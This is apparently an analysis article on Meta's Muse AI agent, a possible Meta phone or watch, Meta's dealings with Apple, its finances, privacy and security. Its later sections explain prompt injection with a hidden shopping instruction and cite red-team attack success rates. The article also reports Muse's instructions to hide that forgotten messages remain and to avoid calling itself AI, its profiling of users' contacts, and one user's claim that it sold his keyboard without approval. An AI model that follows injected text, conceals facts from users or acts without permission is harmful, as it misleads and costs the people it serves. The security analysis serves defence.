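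Bosworth told a journalist that Apple was short of data, computing power, talent and models, although Apple is Meta's new partner. He also said that some Apple employees were considering other jobs. Laporte (2026) wrote in *Apple et Meta*, on the French site MacGeneration, that some might call this picture an alternative reality. The year before, Meta had recruited heavily from Apple's AI teams and had also hired Dye.

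Meta and Apple have clashed before. In 2018, a reporter asked Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, what he would do in Zuckerberg's position after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cook replied, "I wouldn't be in this situation", and Zuckerberg called his comments "extremely glib". After Apple introduced its tracking rules in 2021, Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that Facebook needed to "inflict pain" on Apple. Fried (2026) recalled these exchanges in *"Mommy and daddy" play nice*, an Axios report on the companies' new cooperation.

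Ternus has since taken over from Cook, and AppleInsider's *Meta exec touts newfound Apple love-in amid AI tech power shift* (2026) reported a hint from Meta that the change had helped. But Cook is still at Apple as executive chairman.

Some of the evidence that relations between Meta and Apple are improving is weaker than it looks. 新浪网 cited Meta's new apps for the iPad, Apple TV and CarPlay (Apple's system for cars), and Muse's arrival on the Apple Watch. But developers often make iPad apps without being on good terms with Apple, and Instagram went without one for some 15 years largely by Meta's own choice.

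The best evidence is a joint project that Meta and Apple announced on 15 October. Meta released Muse Spark Open, a version of its AI model that anyone can download, and worked with Apple to run it on Mac Studio desktop computers. 华尔街见闻 reported that Zuckerberg publicly thanked Ternus, who replied enthusiastically. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Fried that the companies had been working together for several months. Wang gave much of the credit to Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive who is now at Meta.

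The model has 816 billion parameters, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. It uses only 42 billion of them at each step, but all of them have to be held in memory. Two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each can do this, and so can four with 256 gigabytes each. The 256-gigabyte version starts at $10,799, so four would cost about $43,000. Running the model this way is a good advertisement for Apple's most expensive desktops and brings Meta more developers.

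The companies could easily agree on this subject because the model runs on the customer's own computers, so Meta never receives what people type into it and the companies' old argument about privacy doesn't arise. The Muse agent, by contrast, runs in Meta's cloud. Only two weeks before the joint announcement, Apple had said it would make Macs ask for permission when AI software requested their data. It was responding to a complaint by Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, that Muse had read private messages on Aten's Mac.

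### What would Meta risk by making a phone?

Apple could hinder Muse with rules that also apply to other companies' software. The new permission request on Macs covers other AI software too, just as App Tracking Transparency applied to every company's apps but hurt Meta the most. Apple could also tighten its rules for background activity or watch apps, and it would usually have a defensible reason.

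This matters because Muse has far more users on other companies' phones than a first Meta phone could realistically attract. Suppose 6 million Muse users have iPhones and stricter rules led 5% of them to stop using it. Meta would lose 300,000 users. For a net gain, a new device would have to bring in more than 300,000 people who didn't already use Muse.

Meta could also lose the chance of a much bigger agreement with Apple. Fried suggested that Apple using Meta's models in Apple Intelligence would be a more significant step. According to reports cited by 华尔街见闻, the companies discussed a similar arrangement in 2024, but Apple dropped the idea over privacy concerns.

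A company can make phones and still work with Apple. Google sells Pixels and supplies Apple with AI models. Samsung, Apple's largest competitor in phones, makes screens for iPhones. Apple also has legal reasons not to punish Meta for making a smartwatch. The US Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, partly over its treatment of other companies' smartwatches, and punishing Meta would give the government another example.

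A modest Muse device would probably do little harm to Meta's relationship with Apple. Apple has tolerated the Charm so far, and has allowed Muse onto a watch that does much the same job as the Charm. A phone that persuaded many people to give up their iPhones could do more harm, but Meta would then depend less on Apple's goodwill.

### OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX

Other companies are also trying to find a new device for AI. OpenAI is developing one with Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. It also has its own assistant, Dots, which Siegler puts alongside Muse as one of the first to come close to a real personal assistant. Amazon and SpaceX reportedly have phone projects too. All three companies have denied that they are building a phone.

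Siegler takes the denials more or less at face value, arguing that these companies don't necessarily want to take on the iPhone directly, because too many others have failed. Instead, they want people to rely on it less, until it is no longer the centre of everyone's personal technology. Siegler thinks Bosworth was describing much the same plan. The press mostly saw a more familiar plan to compete with the iPhone, as in Charlton's (2026) MacRumors report, *Meta Considers iPhone Rival and Revives Smartwatch Plans*.

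Taking over some of the phone's tasks is a more realistic goal than replacing the iPhone, because a device can succeed without doing everything a phone does. Someone who asked the Charm for directions, a reminder and a taxi would take out their phone three fewer times that day. Several devices could each take over a few such tasks.

Companies have been selling devices that reduce the need for a phone for years, but so far most have ended up as accessories to it. Apple added a mobile connection to its watch in 2017 so people could go running without their iPhones, yet Siegler still considers the iPhone arguably more important than ever. Agents might change this, since a watch that can carry out an errand is more useful than one that mostly shows notifications.

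Making the iPhone less central is also a hard goal to fail at, because almost any sales of a new device would look like progress. It would be much clearer whether a company had replaced the iPhone. A fairer measure of Meta's goal would be whether people who own the new device spend less time on their phones.

OpenAI may be the more awkward competitor for Meta, because it wants the same customers and has the same problem with Apple and Google. If both companies release small devices for their agents, most people will have to choose between them, because few will want to carry a Charm, an OpenAI device and a phone.

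### Can Meta afford it?

Reality Labs had revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $4.13 billion, or about $45 million a day, according to 杨. The loss was smaller than a year earlier, but the division still spent more than $10 for every dollar it took in.

Meta's apps earn enough to cover the loss at Reality Labs. They made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the same quarter, after a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general. Without that charge, the profit would have been about $27 billion, more than six times the Reality Labs loss.

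Investors, however, also have Meta's spending and profits to worry about. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reported that capital spending had nearly doubled in a year to $34.9 billion in the quarter. Free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was negative $2.1 billion. Profits were under pressure even before the settlement. In the second quarter, operating profit fell 8% despite a 28% rise in revenue, as costs rose 55% (Meta, 2026).

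Meta now expects Reality Labs, the division that would make a Muse phone, to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, the year that Bosworth wants to be "all about Muse". A smaller loss would be a strange forecast for a company about to build a full smartphone and sell it at a large loss, though Meta could pay for a phone by spending less on virtual reality. A watch that Meta has already spent years developing would fit into the budget more easily.

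### How each company makes money from a device

Apple earns most of its money from an iPhone when somebody buys it. It later earns additional money from app commissions, subscriptions and Google, which has long paid to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Google earns little or nothing from the sale of a Samsung phone, but it makes money whenever the owner clicks on a search advert, and it takes a share of many app purchases.

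Meta already makes money from people with iPhones and Android phones through adverts on Instagram and Facebook. This makes the financial case for a Meta phone harder, because Meta would have to earn extra from its owners, for example by leading them to buy more through Muse or pay for a subscription.

These differences affect which company would lose revenue if people relied less on their phones. Apple would lose little at first, because someone who takes out an iPhone 20% less often has still paid for it. Its sales would fall only if people replaced their phones less often or bought cheaper ones. Google would lose advertising revenue sooner, because a person who asks Muse to find a hotel may never see the adverts in Google's search results.

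Meta could also damage its own business, because people who talk to a Charm and spend less time looking at a phone may see fewer adverts on Instagram. A larger device that showed Instagram videos would avoid this.

### How long would a cheap device take to pay for itself?

Meta hasn't said what it costs to make a Charm, let alone a phone-like device. A made-up example can still show what the result depends on. Two formulas are enough:

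- Loss per device = parts + data plan + support − price
- Payback time in months = loss per device ÷ extra profit per user per month

Every figure in the table is an assumption, for an imaginary phone-like device with a year of mobile data included.

| Item | Assumed amount |
|---|---|
| Parts and assembly | $340 |
| Data plan for one year | $120 |
| Support, repairs and returns | $90 |
| Total cost | $550 |
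| Price | $400 |
| **Loss per device** | **$150** |

Apple would have to charge more than $550 to make a profit on the same device. Meta is willing to wait for its profit, so it could charge at least $150 less.

If each owner brought in an extra $5 of profit a month, Meta would recover its $150 after 30 months. An owner could bring in that $5 by making one $200 purchase a month that they would not otherwise have made through Muse, if Meta took a 3% fee and running the agent for it cost $1.

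The payback time changes a great deal with this one assumption:

| Extra profit per user per month | Payback time |
|---|---|
| $2.50 | 60 months |
| $5 | 30 months |
| $10 | 15 months |
| $20 | 7.5 months |

If people replace the device after three years, Meta needs an extra $4.17 a month to break even. At $2.50 a month, most owners would have stopped using the device long before Meta broke even.

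These amounts are ambitious compared with Meta's current profits. Leaving out the settlement, its apps made a profit of about $2.50 a month for each daily user in the third quarter. Americans are worth far more to the company, and Zuckerberg put Meta's income from each of them at several hundred dollars a year. If that means $300, and the apps' overall profit margin of 42% applies, Meta makes a profit of about $10.50 a month from an American user. An extra $5 would raise that profit by about half. That is a lot to expect from a second device, although Zuckerberg thinks Muse will eventually earn more than the existing apps.

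Meta could afford the initial loss. If it sold a million of these devices, it would lose $150 million, less than 4% of what Reality Labs lost in the third quarter.

The example so far leaves out a bigger cost, development. Suppose Meta spent $1 billion designing the device and its software. With 10 million buyers, this would add $100 to the loss on each device, and at $5 a month the payback time would rise from 30 months to 50. With 1 million buyers, it would add $1,000 per device, and payback would take about 19 years. A larger version of the Charm would cost much less to develop than a true smartphone, so Meta could recover its costs with far fewer customers.

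## What privacy and security problems would a Muse phone or watch raise?

The main new privacy problem is that Meta, instead of Apple or Google, would decide what Muse can reach on the device. The main security problem is prompt injection, which already affects AI agents like Muse. A phone that let Muse read texts and notifications would give attackers more ways to attempt such attacks. But Meta could build protections into its own device that it can't add to an app.

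### What Muse and the Charm collect now

Muse keeps what its user tells it and what it reads in the email, calendar and other accounts the user connects. Most of this stays on the user's virtual machine. Sheasha (2026), writing for Meta in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explained that limited data leaves the machine so that the AI model can process it and Meta can monitor how the system is running.

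Meta can train its models on people's conversations with Muse unless they opt out. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reported that opting out also covers earlier conversations, but only for future development. Meta says it excludes interactions that contain private messages, such as emails, from training. It also promises to keep conversations and the data on the virtual machine out of its advertising systems.

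The advertising promise is more believable than it would be for Instagram, because Meta can make money from Muse in other ways. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) lists subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month in addition to the planned fee on purchases. But the fee creates a different conflict of interest, since Meta earns more when Muse's users buy more. EPIC, a US privacy group, warned in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's interest.

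TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser, and found that Muse updates profiles of its user and the user's contacts every hour. The profiles cover how people met, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Muse also works out which reminders are most effective. The instructions include the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Meta did not dispute the findings.

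Some of this is useful for tasks such as planning a dinner party, where it matters if two guests aren't speaking. But the guests never agreed to it and may not know that Muse exists. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Wired, also reports that security researchers found Muse extracting information about users' contacts.

Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message may stay in the chat. TIME found an instruction not to mention this. Muse also writes general lessons, such as when nudges work best, which Meta uses to improve the product. Muse is supposed to remove names and other identifying details first.

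The Charm adds spoken requests, meeting notes and photos. The same training setting presumably covers what people say to Muse through it. Meta's rules for its smart glasses, which have similar cameras and microphones, are a rough guide to how the company might treat recordings from a phone or watch.

| Data | Meta's rule | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Meta may train on them unless the user opts out, and keeps them from its ad systems | Muse |
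| Emails and Instagram direct messages | Muse can read them if the user connects the account, but Meta excludes them from training | Muse |
| Voice recordings | Meta can keep them for up to a year and have staff review them, unless the owner turns storage off | Glasses |
| Photos and videos | Meta stores them for 30 days if the owner turns on cloud storage | Glasses |
| Data from using the app | Meta keeps it for as long as it needs, decided case by case | Meta AI app, which Charm owners also use for setup |

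### What can people nearby see or refuse?

Under Meta's rule, the Charm's cameras and microphone turn on only when the user activates them. This protects the owner from constant recording, but people nearby can't decide whether they are recorded. They may notice someone holding up a Charm and pressing the button, which is more obvious than looking at somebody through glasses. They are more likely to miss a Charm taking notes on a meeting-room table, especially if they arrive late.

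Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on during recording. In 2021, the Irish and Italian privacy regulators questioned whether people would notice it, and said Facebook had not shown that it had tested the light thoroughly. Phones usually give bystanders even less warning, because the recording indicator is a dot on the screen, which faces the owner. Meta could add an outward-facing light to a phone or watch and wire it so that the camera can't work without it.

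Bystanders also can't control what happens to the pictures. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reported that people had reviewed footage from the glasses. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, Meta says it doesn't use the content of owners' photos and videos for advertising or AI training, but the privacy trade-offs are much bigger when someone uses an AI feature that needs the camera.

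Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told Fried that keeping the data confidential does nothing about the spread of "embedded surveillance systems". He is right that encryption does little for bystanders, because it can keep Meta from seeing a photo, but the person in the photo may object to the device's owner having it.

### What would change on Meta's own device?

A Meta phone would affect Muse's access to data that exists mainly on the phone, such as texts, notifications, screen contents and call audio. It wouldn't change Muse's access to email and other accounts it reaches from the cloud, because a phone's permissions don't apply there.

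An outside check on this kind of data has been useful before. In June 2025, researchers revealed that the Facebook and Instagram apps on Android had been linking people's web browsing to their accounts. Meta's tracking code, which millions of websites use, passed an identifier to the apps through a connection inside the phone, even in private browsing mode. Meta stopped the day the researchers published, and Google said the tracking violated Android's privacy principles. If Meta had controlled the operating system and the browser, it would not have needed a workaround, and outsiders might have found the tracking much harder to detect.

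Apple's new permission request on Macs is another example. If the columnist Jason Aten had been using a Meta computer, he would have had to complain about Muse to Meta, which runs it.

The Neural Band is the closest comparison for a watch. Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026) and a wider Meta policy govern data from the company's wrist devices. The same rules would presumably cover a Meta watch with a heart-rate sensor, whereas data from an Apple Watch can reach Muse only through Apple's health permissions.

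All this is inference about devices that Meta has not announced. Meta could adopt rules as strict as Apple's, and Google would keep some influence if Meta used its version of Android. But Meta could relax its rules in a software update, and no other company could stop it.

### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Suppose a user asks Muse to find a cheap kettle, and one web page includes an instruction in tiny grey print for shopping assistants to choose a different seller. An agent might follow that instruction, though a person would ignore it or never see it.

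This can happen because an AI model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but clever wording can sometimes defeat that training.

In this example, the user ends up with a slightly worse kettle. Meta lists more serious results, including the theft of private data and actions the user never wanted. Under its guideline for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, an agent needs supervision if it can read untrusted material, use private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. Muse needs all three abilities to buy a kettle, because it reads the shop's page, has the user's address and places the order.

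A Meta phone would make the problem harder to contain. An attacker currently has to put malicious instructions in an email, a web page or something else that Muse reads. If Muse read every incoming text, anyone who knew the user's number could send it instructions. A device with a camera could also pick up instructions from a poster.

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool it. The agent works in a closed-off part of its virtual machine, and separate models check for signs of prompt injection. Sheasha wrote that Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting flaws, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

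The virtual machine has had at least one serious flaw. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that it could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta fixed the flaw before releasing Muse to the public, but it shows that the security barriers around an agent can fail, and a phone's operating system would give Meta many more of them to maintain.

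### How often do attacks succeed?

In March 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan and its partners published the results of a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 leading AI models. The 41 scenarios involved using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply.

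About 8,600 attempts, or 3%, succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a lot when attacks cost almost nothing. Someone who sent a malicious text to 10,000 agents would succeed with about 50. The rate for Muse could be much lower, because developers have released better models since then and Muse has other defences. It could also be higher, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

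Agents that operate phones did worse in an earlier study, *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu et al., 2025). The researchers placed misleading content in parts of Android apps that ordinary outsiders can fill in, so the attacker needed no control over the phone or the app. In the hand-written scenarios, this content misled the agents 28.8% of the time on average. Today's models would probably do better, but the study is a good match for a Meta phone on which Muse reads the screen, because strangers write much of what appears there.

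### How well do approvals protect users?

Muse's requests for approval should stop many simple attacks. GeekRadar noted that the app shows the request directly, so the user can check details such as an email's recipient. If a web page tricked Muse into writing to a stranger, the user could notice the stranger's address.

Approval would not help much with the kettle. The user would see a request to pay $40 for the kettle they asked for, but not that another shop sold the same one for $32. Some permissions also last for an agreed period, so Muse may not ask again before each action they cover. And approval can't help if the request never appears, as the Threads user said happened when Muse sold his keyboard.

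People also get used to approving permission requests. In a 2012 study of Android, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic was worried that people stop paying close attention, though the approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests, since most of them were probably fine.

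People take some warnings seriously. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that users ignored fewer than a quarter of those about malicious software and phishing. These warnings were rare and filled the whole window. Muse's approval requests would probably work better if they were also rare and appeared mainly for unusual actions, such as a large payment or one to a new recipient.

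A Meta watch could make this worse, even though quick approvals are one of the better reasons to make one. A watch can show a price and a shop's name, but not a whole email or the three other kettles Muse considered. People would also often answer while walking or talking to someone. A phone-like device would have room to show what Muse rejected and why, which might have helped the kettle buyer.

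### How could Meta make its own device safer?

On an iPhone, Muse's approval request is just part of an app. On its own device, Meta could reserve part of the screen for approvals and let only a small, separate piece of software draw there. An attacker who had fooled Muse or taken over another app could not then change the amount shown. The Charm's fingerprint button could confirm that the owner was approving the request.

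A phone could also handle some private data without sending it to the cloud. For example, if Muse needed a security code texted by a dentist's office, the phone could find the text and send only the code.

Meta's biggest planned privacy improvement, a Confidential VM, doesn't require a new device. In September, Meta promised it by the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. SiliconANGLE reported that it would use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to keep even the computer's operator from reading the data inside. A Meta phone or watch could store the user's key in a dedicated security chip.

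This would be a major improvement, but it would leave some risk. Muse works even when its user is away, so the protected part of the server must be able to read the data during that time. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from leading versions of this technology using less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server. Meta has that access in its own data centres. If Meta also wrote the phone's software, users would have to trust Meta not to copy the key, whereas with an iPhone, another company controls the device that holds the key.

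Independent inspection could replace some of the lost check. Apple lets researchers examine the software on the servers that handle some Apple Intelligence requests, and Meta could do the same with a phone's operating system. Meta has already shown some openness with Muse by letting users read the files that TIME's findings came from.

### Which laws would apply?

The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations and imposed a 20-year order that took effect in 2020. The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of each new product before release and an independent assessor to check its privacy programme. A Muse phone would therefore have some outside oversight, but the assessor mostly examines Meta's procedures. This is a much less direct check than Apple blocking an app from reading texts.

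The device's owner must also follow state recording laws. California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent before someone records a private conversation. A Charm owner who wants Muse to take notes at a Los Angeles meeting should ask everyone there first.

Meta launched Muse in the EU on 7 December (*Meet Muse*, 2026). The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects people whose data a company handles even if they have never used its products. This could cause problems for Muse, which profiles its users' contacts. In 2021, the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly because WhatsApp had not properly informed non-users whose phone numbers were in its users' address books. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

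The EU's AI Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. TIME found an instruction for Muse never to call itself "AI" in voice mode. That may be acceptable with users, who presumably know what Muse is. But if a Meta phone let Muse call a dentist's office, the receptionist would not know they were talking to an AI, so Muse would have to say so.

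A phone or watch would also bring Meta under rules for hardware. Meta dropped Portal after four years, but from 11 December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected devices to fix security flaws for as long as people can expect to use the product, usually at least five years.
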